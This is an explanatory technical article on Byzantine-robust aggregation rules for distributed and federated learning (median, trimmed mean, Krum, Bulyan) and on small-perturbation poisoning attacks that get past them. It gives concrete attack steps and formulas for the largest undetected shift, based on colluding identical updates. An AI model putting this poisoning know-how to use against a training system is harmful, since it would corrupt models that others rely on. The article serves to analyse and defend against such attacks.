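# Small-perturbation attacks on distributed and federated learning, and why distance-based defences miss them

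## How a server combines updates and filters out outliers

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Each computer uses its own share of the data to calculate a change to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and a central server combines these proposed changes into one. Federated learning is a variant in which the data belong to the participants and never leave their devices. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating for small firms at WeBank as working examples.

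The server cannot see how a participant computed its update, so a faulty or malicious participant can send anything. Researchers have developed rules that discard or down-weight updates far from the rest. Small-perturbation attacks get past these rules. The malicious participants send updates that differ from the honest ones by no more than the honest ones differ from each other, but they shift a very large number of parameters at once in a direction they choose, which reduces the model's accuracy.

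### One round of training

The usual protocol is synchronous stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The model's d parameters form a vector x, and a cost function Q measures how badly the model does its task with those parameters. The gradient ∇Q(x) is the vector of slopes of Q, one for each parameter, and a small step against it lowers the cost. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe round t as follows:

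1. The server sends its current parameters x_t to all n workers.
2. Each honest worker i draws a random sample of data (a mini-batch) and computes from it a vector v_i, its estimate of the gradient.
3. Each worker sends its vector to the server, which waits for all of them. If nothing arrives from a worker, the server counts its vector as zero.
4. The server turns the n vectors into one with an aggregation rule F and takes a step: x_{t+1} = x_t − γ_t · F(v_1, …, v_n). The learning rate γ_t sets the length of the step.

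F is usually the plain average. Each honest estimate differs from the true gradient by a random amount because each worker used a different sample. Averaging n independent estimates shrinks that error by a factor of √n.

In some papers the workers send new parameters instead of gradients, and "update" here means either one. In *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), each worker trains on its own chunk of data and returns the resulting parameters. If the worker takes just one step, these parameters carry the same information as the gradient, since the server knows x_t and γ_t and can recover the gradient.

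In federated learning, the training data stay on their owners' phones or computers, each owner may hold very little data, and the connection to the server is slow (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017, *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*). To reduce communication, clients (the usual word for workers here) commonly take several local steps before they report, and the server calls on only some of them in each round. Honest clients' data also differ systematically, because one person's messages or photographs are not a random sample of everybody's. In the classical distributed setting, every worker's data are independent draws from the same distribution (i.i.d.), so honest updates scatter around a common centre. Most of the theory below assumes i.i.d. data. Without that assumption, an update far from the others may come from an honest client with unusual data.

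### What the attacker controls and knows

A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything, whether through fault or malice. The overview *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) traces this threat model to 1982 work on the reliability of computer systems with malfunctioning components. According to *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of Blanchard and colleagues' paper, causes of Byzantine behaviour include software bugs, network delays, biased local data and deliberate attack. Because a deliberate attack is the worst case, a rule that withstands it also handles accidental faults.

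Suppose that m of the n workers are Byzantine and collude. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) assume that the attacker is omniscient but not omnipotent. It knows the code and data of the server and of every worker, and it reads all honest updates before it chooses its own. It can submit only m vectors, and it cannot alter the server, impersonate an honest worker or delay messages. Chen and colleagues also let the attacker take over a different set of machines in every round. Their attacker knows the random numbers that the server draws, so the server gains nothing by averaging a random subset of the updates.

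A proof that a defence withstands an omniscient attacker is a strong result, but an attack that needs omniscience is less worrying in practice. Baruch and colleagues consider a weaker attacker, who sees only the data of the workers it controls.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, which lower the model's overall accuracy, from targeted attacks, which cause errors only on inputs the attacker chooses, such as a stop sign with a certain sticker on it. This discussion concerns untargeted attacks.

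Nearly all the rules require the server to supply m, the number of Byzantine workers, or an upper limit on it. *Fast and Secure Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2019) describes this number as a contract between the rule's designer and its user. If more workers turn Byzantine than the contract allows, the rule's guarantee no longer holds.

### One extreme value ruins the average

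Take seven workers and look at a single coordinate of their updates. Six workers are honest and send

0.3, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5.

Suppose six honest workers send updates that average 1.0, and a seventh, Byzantine worker sends −20. The average of all seven is (6 − 20)/7 = −2.0, so the server takes a step twice as long as it should, in the wrong direction.

A worker that knows the others' sum, here 6, can make the average come out at −2 by sending 7 × (−2) − 6 = −20. The same calculation works for any other target, and in every coordinate at once. Blanchard and colleagues prove that if the server combines the updates by any weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single Byzantine worker can make the result equal to any vector. Fixed weights therefore do not help, and the server must inspect the values before deciding how much weight to give each one.

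### Medians and trimmed means

The simplest remedies treat each coordinate separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse two of them. For the coordinate-wise median, the server sets

F_j = median of v_{1,j}, …, v_{n,j}

for every coordinate j, where v_{i,j} is the j-th coordinate of worker i's update. In the example the sorted values are −20, 0.3, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, and the fourth of them is 1.0. Had the Byzantine worker sent −20 million, the median would still be 1.0.

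For the trimmed mean, the server discards the m largest and the m smallest values in each coordinate and averages the other n − 2m:

F_j = (1/(n − 2m)) · Σ v_{i,j}, summed over the values that remain.

With m = 1, the server drops −20 and 1.5, and the mean of the other five values is 4.5/5 = 0.90. A second version of the trimmed mean keeps the n − 2m values nearest to the median, on whichever side they lie. Here −20 and 0.3 are furthest from the median of 1.0, so the server keeps 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, with a mean of 1.14. Baruch and colleagues mention a third version, which keeps the n − m values nearest to the median and in this example recovers the honest average exactly.

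These rules work as long as the Byzantine workers are a minority, n ≥ 2m + 1. In the first trimmed mean, for example, the server removes m values above any Byzantine value that survives the trimming. At most m − 1 of those can be Byzantine, so at least one honest value is as high or higher. Likewise, at least one honest value is as low or lower. Every value in the average therefore lies within the range of the honest values. This protects against a Byzantine worker that sends −20, but not against one that sends 0.3.

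### Rules that compare whole vectors

The geometric median extends the median to vectors without taking the coordinates apart. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

F = the y that minimises Σ_i ‖y − v_i‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. As Chen and colleagues point out, squaring the distances in this formula gives back the plain average. The square makes all the difference, because with squared distances a worker's influence grows in proportion to how far away it is, while without the square every worker pulls on y with the same force at any distance. In one coordinate the geometric median coincides with the ordinary median, so the example again yields 1.0. It too withstands any minority. Chen and colleagues use a variant in which the server first sorts the workers into groups, averages within each group and takes the geometric median of the group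 averages. They prove that it tolerates m Byzantine workers if 2(1 + ε)m ≤ n, for an arbitrarily small constant ε > 0. Grouping reduces the noise but has a drawback that Yin and colleagues note: one Byzantine worker in every group is enough to defeat the method.

The server can instead select the submitted vector closest to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that the obvious version, picking the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the rest, can fail when two workers collude. Suppose the worker that sent 1.5 also turns Byzantine and sends −124.5, while the first attacker still sends −20. This moves the mean of all seven values to exactly −20. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server rejects −124.5 but selects −20.

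A brute-force remedy would be to examine every subset of n − m updates and average the one whose updates are closest together. El Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that with 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine, there would be about 1.4 · 10^16 subsets, and a single round would take more than five months at a billion subsets per second.

Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, Krum, is a cheap compromise. For each update the server looks only at the n − m − 2 other updates nearest to it and adds up the squared distances:

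s(i) = Σ ‖v_i − v_j‖², summed over the n − m − 2 nearest neighbours j of i.

Krum then adopts the single update with the lowest score. In the original example, with m = 1, each value has four neighbours. For 1.1 these are 1.0, 1.3, 0.8 and 1.5, so its score is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.30. The other honest scores are 0.39 (for 1.0), 0.42 (for 1.3), 0.63 (for 0.8), 0.94 (for 1.5) and 2.38 (for 0.3). The score for −20 is about 1,731, so Krum outputs 1.1. Krum also resists the trick with two colluders, because −124.5 is too far away to be a neighbour of any honest value and so no longer helps −20 get selected.

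Krum requires 2m + 2 < n, where n is the number of workers and m is the number of Byzantine workers, so it tolerates at most 23 Byzantine workers out of 50. Baruch and colleagues give the limit as ⌈n/2⌉ − 1, which is slightly too high because it would allow 24.

Krum discards all updates but one, and the one it keeps is as noisy as any single worker's. Multi-Krum reduces this noise by averaging the k updates with the lowest scores. In the example, k = 4 gives (1.1 + 1.0 + 1.3 + 0.8)/4 = 1.05. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui require n ≥ 2m + 3 and allow k up to n − m − 2. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines the score with one more neighbour and allows k up to n − m. It also reports that practitioners generally prefer Multi-Krum to Krum. Flower, a federated-learning framework, implements both rules, again with scores over the n − m − 2 nearest updates (*Source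 code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*).

Bulyan, introduced by El Mhamdi and colleagues, combines both approaches to stop an update that is close to the others overall from carrying a large error in one coordinate. The server first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time moving the chosen update into a selection set, until the set holds n − 2m updates. Then, for each coordinate, it averages the n − 4m selected values closest to their median. Bulyan needs n ≥ 4m + 3, so just under a quarter of the workers can be Byzantine.

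Seven workers are the minimum for m = 1, and the last of the repeated Krum passes would have no neighbours left to score. For this illustration, we can rank the values just once, using the scores above. The five values with the lowest scores are 1.1, 1.0, 1.3, 0.8 and 1.5. Their median is 1.1, and averaging the three values nearest to it (1.0, 1.1 and 1.3) gives 1.13.

| Aggregation rule | Output in the example (honest average: 1.0) | Workers needed | Largest m with 50 workers |
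|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −2.0 | no Byzantine worker | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | n ≥ 2m + 1 | 24 |
| Trimmed mean, extremes discarded | 0.90 | n ≥ 2m + 1 | 24 |
| Trimmed mean, n − 2m values nearest the median | 1.14 | n ≥ 2m + 1 | 24 |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | n ≥ 2m + 1 | 24 |
| Krum | 1.1 | n ≥ 2m + 3 | 23 |
| Multi-Krum, k = 4 | 1.05 | n ≥ 2m + 3 | 23 |
| Bulyan | 1.13 | n ≥ 4m + 3 | 11 |

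All the robust rules discard −20. Most of them still give a result slightly off the honest average, because they have no way to identify the bad value and discard some honest values with it. Later proposals shorten updates that are far from a reference point (centered clipping) or assess them using signals other than distance.

### What Krum guarantees

Blanchard and colleagues did more than propose a rule. They also defined what a rule must achieve for training to succeed, and called it (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, where f is their symbol for m. Let g be the true gradient, and let the honest updates be independent draws from one distribution with mean g. A rule F is (α, f)-resilient, for some angle α of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, if two conditions hold whatever the f Byzantine vectors may be:

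(i) ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0;

(ii) for r = 2, 3 and 4, a linear combination of products of the honest updates' own moments limits E‖F‖^r.

Here E denotes the average over the random samples that the honest workers draw, and ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. It is positive exactly when the angle between a and b is less than 90 degrees. Condition (i) therefore means that, on average, the server's step goes more with the true gradient than against it. Condition (ii) limits how often the output is very large.

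The term sin α comes from a simple picture. If the average output lies within a distance r of g, then its inner product with g is at least ‖g‖² − r‖g‖, and writing sin α for r/‖g‖ turns this into the right-hand side of (i). The proof for Krum consists in finding such an r. Blanchard and colleagues obtain

sin α = η(n, m) · √d · σ / ‖g‖, with η² = 2 · [n − m + (m(n − m − 2) + m²(n − m − 1)) / (n − 2m − 2)].

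The quantity √d · σ is the typical distance between one honest update and the true gradient over all d coordinates. The guarantee holds if 2m + 2 < n and the right-hand side of the first formula is below 1.

The main part of the proof covers the case where Krum selects a Byzantine vector. To be selected, that vector must score no worse than every honest one. Each honest update has m + 1 updates outside its neighbourhood, and at least one of those is honest, so any Byzantine vector inside the neighbourhood is no further away than some honest one. The disagreement among honest workers therefore limits how far a selected Byzantine vector can be from the gradient, but the proof does not rule out Krum selecting one.

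The noise condition is hard to meet. For seven workers and m = 1, η² is 18, so η is about 4.2. In the example, the honest values scatter around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.38, and 4.2 × 0.38 is about 1.6. Because this exceeds 1, the theorem does not apply, even though Krum's answer of 1.1 was good. Mini-batches three times as large would divide the scatter by √3 and reduce the figure to 0.94. The guarantee would then hold, but with a factor 1 − sin α of only 0.06. For 50 workers, 11 of them Byzantine, η is about 21.5, so the noise of an honest update, over all coordinates together, must stay under 5% of the gradient's length.

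The condition is bound to fail near the end of training, because the gradient shrinks towards zero while the sampling noise generally does not. Blanchard and colleagues interpret their convergence theorem as guaranteeing that the parameters reach a region where ‖∇Q‖ ≤ η · √d · σ, which they call "almost flat". They acknowledge that Byzantine workers may use the noise inside this region to bias the server's choice. A flat region also does not necessarily contain a good model, because a neural network's cost function has many flat regions.

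Theorists have since moved to a measure that doesn't use the angle. Bareilles and colleagues divide the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average by the honest updates' variance (their mean squared distance from that average), and call the worst possible value of this ratio κ*. For 50 workers, 11 of them Byzantine, they bound κ* between 1.6 and 8.1 for Krum, and between 1.6 and 4.9 for Multi-Krum with k = n − m. They present this as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, although El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui offered a proof of its (α, f)-resilience in 2019.

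Their lower limit for all aggregation rules matters more here. κ* is finite only if n > 2m, and it cannot be lower than m/(n − 2m). With 11 Byzantine workers among 50, that minimum is 11/28, or about 0.39. An error of √0.39 ≈ 0.63 standard deviations of the honest updates in every coordinate produces this ratio, so even the best provable guarantee of this kind would have to allow an error that large.

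### The premise that harm requires distance

All these rules protect the server from updates that lie far from the others, but an attacker can still influence the result with updates that lie close to them. The trimmed mean only keeps each coordinate within the range of the honest values. For Bulyan, El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that each coordinate of the output stays, on average, within a constant multiple of the ordinary disagreement between honest workers on that coordinate. This limit is much tighter than Krum's, but it is not zero.

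Random errors largely cancel over many rounds, but colluding workers can choose small errors that add up. According to Baruch and colleagues, earlier attacks and defences assumed instead that a malicious aim requires a large change to at least some parameters. This seemed reasonable because SGD copes well with a little random noise and sometimes even converges better with it, so an error no larger than the noise looked harmless.

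Distance-based defences assume that an update must lie far from the others to do harm. Yin and colleagues had already cast doubt on this in 2018, when they remarked that Byzantine workers sending only moderate values are hard to detect and can still cause a significant loss of performance. Baruch and colleagues later contradicted the assumption directly with the Little Is Enough attack, which shifts every coordinate by a small multiple of the standard deviation of the honest updates.

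## Why distance says little when a model has many parameters

The server computes the Euclidean distance between two updates by squaring their difference in each coordinate, adding the squares and taking the square root. The result doesn't show which coordinates differed. If two updates with 10,000 coordinates differ by 1 in every coordinate, their distance is √10,000 = 100. The distance is also 100 if they differ by 100 in one coordinate and agree in all the others.

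Krum and the geometric median depend entirely on such distances. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes them as rules that treat each update as indivisible and give it a single weight, and uses this to save computing time. The server compresses every update into a much shorter vector with a map that nearly preserves distances, and runs the rule on the short vectors. The rule works almost as before, even though the short vectors don't show which parameters were unusual.

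### A large error in one coordinate

In 2018, El Mhamdi and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this weakness. If the honest values in each of the d coordinates have the same standard deviation σ, the distance between two honest updates is of order σ√d. An attacker can change one coordinate by that entire distance, and the malicious update will still be no further from the honest updates than they are from each other.

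The network they trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, had about 80,000 parameters, so √d is about 283. Their network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, had about a million, so √d is about 1,000. One parameter's value can therefore be off by hundreds of standard deviations without making the update look distant.

Choosing another measure of distance changes where the defence is weak but doesn't remove the weakness. If the server raises the differences to the power p instead of squaring them, and takes the p-th root of the sum, the margin in one coordinate grows like the p-th root of d, so a larger p shrinks it. In the limit of large p, the distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, and a single huge error becomes conspicuous. But the attacker can then change every other coordinate by up to that largest difference without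 increasing the distance. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore shifted every coordinate when they attacked rules that use this distance. On MNIST, all the rules they tried produced ineffective models.

Against Euclidean distance, their attacker proceeds as follows in each round:

1. It reads all the honest updates and calculates their average.
2. It adds an amount γ to one coordinate of this average.
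3. It estimates the largest γ for which the aggregation rule still selects the resulting vector.
4. All m Byzantine workers send that vector.

Each identical copy has m − 1 neighbours at distance zero, which lowers its Krum score. El Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that γ can be of order σ√m · √d when there are as many Byzantine workers as Krum allows. They add that the attacker may not need to read the honest updates. These scatter around the true gradient, so an attacker with its own data can estimate the gradient and add γ to the estimate.

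### What one bad coordinate did to MNIST and CIFAR-10

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Krum and a version of the geometric median that picks the submitted update with the smallest total distance to the others. The MNIST experiment had 30 honest workers and 27 Byzantine ones, which attacked only for the first 50 epochs (in this paper an epoch is one round). Under both rules, the model was still ineffective 950 epochs after the attack ended. On CIFAR-10, with 21 honest workers and 18 Byzantine ones, the attack continued throughout. By epoch 1000, accuracy under Krum had fallen by 33%, and the geometric median had failed to produce a useful model.

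The brute-force search for the tightest subset of updates preserved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and withstood the short MNIST attack, but its test was easier. Because the rule is slow, El Mhamdi and colleagues ran it with 5 Byzantine and 6 honest workers, and they gave each worker larger batches, which reduces the noise that can conceal an attack. Their estimate of γ for this rule also lacks the factor √m. When they raised the initial learning rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.1 to 0.5, the brute-force rule failed too.

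El Mhamdi and colleagues explain that an oversized step in one parameter among 80,000 can ruin a model because it pushes the parameters into a region that ordinary training rarely reaches, where they found only mediocre or useless models. When the attack succeeds, training under Krum still converges, as has been proved, but to one of these poor models. The size of the step depends on the learning rate, and a further experiment supports their account. With 9 Byzantine and 30 honest workers on MNIST, Krum failed at an initial learning rate of 1 but withstood the attack at 0.2, though the model learned much more slowly.

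As a remedy, El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan, whose second stage works coordinate by coordinate and drops any value hundreds of standard deviations from the others. In the tests with 9 Byzantine and 30 honest workers, Bulyan matched the accuracy of a plain average over the honest updates on both tasks. It slows training somewhat when nobody attacks, because the server still discards good values. They found that the slowdown became small once each worker used about 24 images per batch on MNIST, or 36 on CIFAR-10.

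### A small shift in every coordinate

The Little Is Enough attack of Baruch and colleagues spreads its distance from the mean over all the coordinates, so that no single value looks odd. They argued that even the best honest update has some parameters far from the mean, whereas a malicious update can stay moderately close to it in every parameter.

Assume that the honest updates are independent draws with mean μ_j and standard deviation σ in each coordinate j, and that every Byzantine worker sends μ_j + zσ. There are three kinds of squared distance:

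- Between two honest updates it is about 2σ²d. Each update contributes its own noise, with variance σ² per coordinate.
- Between an honest and a malicious update it is about (1 + z²)σ²d. The honest update contributes σ² per coordinate and the shift contributes z²σ².
- Between two malicious updates it is 0, because they are identical.

A malicious update carries no noise of its own, so with z = 0 it would sit exactly at the mean. Its squared distance from each honest update would be σ²d, while the squared distance between two honest updates is 2σ²d. In many dimensions, the honest updates form a shell of radius σ√d around their mean, with none near the centre. The attacker can therefore move its update almost σ√d from the mean, in any direction, and still keep it closer to every honest update than the honest updates are to each other.

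The distances also vary very little. If the noise is normally distributed, the squared distance between two honest updates typically deviates from 2σ²d by a fraction √(2/d), which is 0.5% for the MNIST network. This predictability helps the attacker, because it knows in advance how close its update has to be to the honest ones. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) remarks that distances become "almost meaningless" in very high dimension, but "predictable" would be more accurate.

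Now take the numbers from Baruch and colleagues' experiments, n = 51 and m = 12. Krum adds up the squared distances to the 37 nearest updates. For a malicious update, 11 of these are copies at distance zero and the other 26 are honest, so the score is

26 · (1 + z²) · σ²d, which is 52σ²d at z = 1.

When z = 1, an honest update is equally far from all the others, so its score is 37 · 2σ²d = 74σ²d. Krum therefore selects the malicious update by a wide margin.

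If z is greater than 1, an honest update's 37 nearest neighbours are all honest and its score stays at 74σ²d, while the malicious score keeps rising. For general n and m, the malicious score is (n − 2m − 1)(1 + z²)σ²d and the honest score is 2(n − m − 2)σ²d. Krum selects the malicious update as long as

z² < (n − 3) / (n − 2m − 1).

| Byzantine workers among 51 | Neighbours counted | Malicious score at z = 1, in units of σ²d | Honest score at z = 1, in units of σ²d | Limit on z |
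|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 96 | 96 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 46 | 88 | 92 | 1.04 |
| 12 | 37 | 52 | 74 | 1.36 |
| 24 | 25 | 4 | 50 | 4.90 |

Krum selects a single malicious worker, with no copies to support it, at any z below 1. Baruch and colleagues likewise observed that only one worker needs to send the malicious parameters when the server uses Krum. With three malicious workers, the scores at z = 1 are much closer, at 88 and 92, but the gap is still several times larger than the random variation expected in a model of this size. Three of 51 workers is roughly the 5% at which Baruch and colleagues saw accuracy on CIFAR-10 drop by 33% under Krum, with z = 1. Multi-Krum did no better in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024). At a 5% malicious share, the Little Is Enough attack cut the best validation accuracy to 15%, while two other gradient attacks left it above 60%.

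The calculation also covers the single-coordinate attack. If the attacker puts the whole zσ√d shift into one coordinate, all distances and Krum scores stay the same. With the maximum number of Byzantine workers, n = 2m + 3, the limit on z becomes √m, so the shift can reach σ√m · √d, which matches El Mhamdi and colleagues' estimate for one coordinate. For the 27 attackers in the MNIST experiment, that is about 1,470 standard deviations.

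### The part played by identical copies

*Fall of Empires* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example. Six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.22, and three Byzantine workers all send −0.1. Krum scores each value by the sum of its squared distances to the four nearest other values, and selects the value with the lowest score. For a Byzantine value, the nearest four are the two other copies of −0.1, which add nothing, and the honest values 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.01 + 0.0144 = 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, for the value 0. Krum therefore selects −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest mean.

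Several later attacks use the same technique. *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) considers attackers who add random noise to their models. Different noise for each attacker would move their updates apart, so they all send the same noisy vector. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), the attackers all send the average of their individual updates.

Checking for exact duplicates would not help a server much, because the supporting updates in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) are random vectors within a small distance of the main one. The paper also notes that, with this support, the main update only has to be close to n − 2m − 1 honest updates, which is 26 of the 39 in the example with 12 attackers.

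*Secure-CHG* (2026) derives the same distances and concludes that a defence that ranks updates by distance cannot separate attackers from honest noise. The Krum scores suggest a worse problem, since the malicious update ranks ahead of the honest ones. *Secure-CHG* also links the failure to the late stage of training, when the honest updates become very small, but Krum makes the same choice early and late because the factor σ²d appears in both scores and cancels out. The harm grows late in training because a shift of the same size relative to the noise is larger relative to a shrinking gradient.

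The failure does not require the participants' data to differ. The calculation assumed i.i.d. data, and ordinary sampling noise in many dimensions was enough to leave the centre of the honest updates empty. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) points out that Krum may select an attacker positioned at the centre of widely dispersed honest updates, but attributes this to heterogeneous data.

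### Where the calculation disagrees with the experiment

Baruch and colleagues used z = 1 on CIFAR-10, so those results fit the table, but their MNIST results do not. For MNIST they set z = 1.5 with 12 malicious workers, which gives a malicious update a score of 26 · 3.25 = 84.5, against 74 for an honest one, in units of σ²d. Krum should therefore have chosen an honest worker, but they report that it selected the malicious parameters and performed worst of all the defences.

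The derivation assumes that every coordinate has the same spread, but the limit stays at 1.36 without this assumption, because the sum of the σ_j² simply replaces σ²d in every distance. Correlations between coordinates are a more plausible cause. They leave the average distances unchanged but make individual distances scatter more widely, as if the model had far fewer parameters. Krum's choice would then vary from round to round, and could favour either the malicious update or the honest ones. Baruch and colleagues do not say in how many rounds Krum chose the malicious update.

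It is also unclear what the attackers knew. A NeurIPS (2019) reviewer of Baruch and colleagues' paper complained that the evaluation does not say whether the 12 malicious workers were omniscient. If they estimated the mean and standard deviation from their own 12 updates, the limit would rise or fall, depending on their formula for the standard deviation, but only by about 0.03, which is too little to explain the result.

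A different version of Krum would explain the discrepancy. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) defines the score as a sum of unsquared distances, which makes large distances count for less and raises the limit to about 1.75. FedSecurity's *bulyan_defense.py* also sums unsquared distances, using n − m neighbours, which gives a limit of about 1.72. Either version would select the malicious update at z = 1.5. However, Baruch and colleagues' paper gives the formula with squared distances and n − m − 2 neighbours, and nothing connects FedSecurity's code to their experiments. The cause is therefore not established. Recalculating the scores from the updates of an actual training run would probably settle it.

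Krum's proven guarantee is too loose to show whether it withstands a small-perturbation attack. For a slightly modified Krum with m Byzantine workers among n, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that κ*, the ratio of squared error to honest variance, is at most 6(1 + m/(n − 2m)). With 12 Byzantine workers among 51, this limit is 8.7, which would allow the attack to use any shift z up to 2.9 standard deviations.

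### What Bulyan's bound allows

Bulyan stops the single-coordinate attack, consistent with its proven bound on the error in each coordinate. El Mhamdi and colleagues state this bound in terms of the spread of the whole vector, which they call σ. Here, R denotes that spread and σ denotes the spread in one coordinate. The bound per coordinate is then of order R/√d. The last step of the proof divides a bound for the whole vector by √d, which requires the noise to be about equally strong in all coordinates. In that case R = σ√d, so the bound per coordinate is of order σ.

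For one coordinate this is a great improvement. In the MNIST network, an error of 283σ shrinks to a few σ at most. But the bound applies to each coordinate separately, and an attacker can use all of them at once. The length of the total shift is then

√(d · (R/√d)²) = R.

This is again 283σ, the same order of magnitude as the single-coordinate error that Bulyan was designed to prevent. The bound reduces the error in any one coordinate by a factor of √d, but it does not reduce the possible length of the whole shift.

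All guarantees for individual coordinates have this weakness. Tripathi and colleagues describe it for the median and the trimmed mean, where an attack can be small in every coordinate yet large as a whole. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026), it appears as a factor of √d in the guarantee for the coordinate-wise median. The factor arises because the sum of the absolute errors can be up to √d times their Euclidean length, with equality exactly when the errors in all coordinates are equally large.

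An upper bound does not prove that an attacker can reach it, but Bulyan's first stage, at least, does little to exclude malicious updates. Suppose again that 12 of 51 workers are malicious and that z is below 1. Repeating the Krum calculation after each selection shows that Bulyan picks all 12 malicious copies before any honest update, so they make up 12 of the 27 updates in the selection set. Whether they also control the median in the second stage depends on how many honest values lie beyond the shifted one, and hence on z. The attack also reduced accuracy under Bulyan in Baruch and colleagues' experiments.

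A rule could in principle do better by measuring the spread of the honest updates in one direction at a time. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) analyses guarantees based on the direction in which the honest updates vary most, rather than their total spread R. If the updates vary about equally in all directions, this can tighten the guarantee by a factor of up to √d, but the gain is much smaller with few workers. The updates of 39 honest workers can vary in at most 38 directions around their average, so the spread in the widest direction is at least R/√38, or about a sixth of R. For the MNIST network, such a guarantee would still have to allow for a shift of roughly 46σ in total length, or 0.16σ in every coordinate.

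## The range in which a shifted value looks ordinary

The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so a value's rank among the n values for that parameter matters, rather than how far the whole update lies from the others. Baruch and colleagues therefore analysed the attack in one dimension, asking how far a group of identical malicious values can lie from the honest average and still occupy the middle of the sorted list. That distance depends on how many honest workers happen to send more extreme values.

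### How a minority captures the median

Suppose 24 of 50 workers are Byzantine, and let μ_j and σ_j be the mean and standard deviation of the honest values at a single coordinate j. All 24 Byzantine workers send the same value v, somewhat above μ_j. If two honest workers happen to send values above v, those values rank first and second from the top, and the copies of v take places 3 to 26. The median is the average of the 25th and 26th values, so it equals v.

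A trimmed mean that keeps the n − 2m values nearest to the median doesn't help. Here it keeps only two values, and both are v because 24 copies of v equal the median.

In general, the attacker needs

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m

honest values beyond its own, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It can't make honest workers send extreme values, but it can predict how many will. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, a share Φ(z) of them lies below μ_j + zσ_j, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the rest lies above. The attacker picks the largest z that should still leave s honest values beyond it, and every Byzantine worker sends μ_j + zσ_j in every coordinate. Many later papers subtract zσ_j instead, which makes no difference to the ranks if the distribution is symmetric.

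### Two formulas for the largest shift

In the first version of their paper, Baruch and colleagues look for the largest z with

Φ(z) < (n − s)/n.

For 50 workers and 24 attackers, s = 2 and the right-hand side is 48/50 = 0.96, so z is 1.75. This formula has the wrong denominator. The s extreme values have to come from the n − m honest workers, not from all n. The later form corrects this:

Φ(z) < (n − m − s)/(n − m).

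Now the right-hand side is 24/26 = 0.923, and z falls to 1.43. The corrected form appears in a 2019 review of Baruch and colleagues' paper. Zhang and colleagues also use it, as does *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), though both write the numerator as n − ⌊n/2 + 1⌋, which is the same number. *FedGEMS* (2021) still uses the old form. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) gives a limit of about 1.5 for the same 50 workers, much closer to the corrected value than to the old one.

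Baruch and colleagues state that with high probability enough honest workers will lie beyond the malicious value. The binomial distribution gives the actual probability for one coordinate:

| Workers, of whom Byzantine | Honest values needed (s) | Formula | Largest z | Honest values expected beyond it | Chance that the malicious value is the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 24 | 2 | first | 1.75 | 1.0 | 28% |
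| 50, 24 | 2 | later | 1.43 | 2.0 | 60% |
| 51, 12 | 14 | first | 0.60 | 10.7 | 16% |
| 51, 12 | 14 | later | 0.36 | 14.0 | 56% |

Even the corrected formula only makes the *expected* number of extreme honest values equal to the number the attacker needs. This gives the attacker slightly better than even odds on each parameter, which isn't "high probability". In a model with a million parameters, the malicious value would be the median in somewhat more than half of them, which may well be enough to do damage.

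The table also shows that the limit on z rises with the attacker's share of the workers. An attacker with almost half of the workers needs only a couple of honest values to lie further from the mean than its own, so z can be large. If it has only a quarter, more than a third of the honest workers must lie that far out, so z must be smaller.

### Testing the premises

The argument needs collusion, a normal distribution of honest values, i.i.d. data, and enough corrupted workers to estimate μ_j and σ_j.

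The attackers must collude, because if half of them shifted their values up and the other half down, the median would stay where it was. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (2022) describes how the Byzantine workers communicate, estimate the mean and spread together, and then try to distort the median.

Normality is an approximation. Baruch and colleagues derive it from the assumption that the workers' parameters are i.i.d., but i.i.d. draws can follow any distribution. A better justification is that each worker averages over a mini-batch, and averages of many independent terms tend to be normal, though less so when the gradients are skewed or the batches are small. Yin and colleagues' analysis of the median uses the variance and skewness instead of assuming normality.

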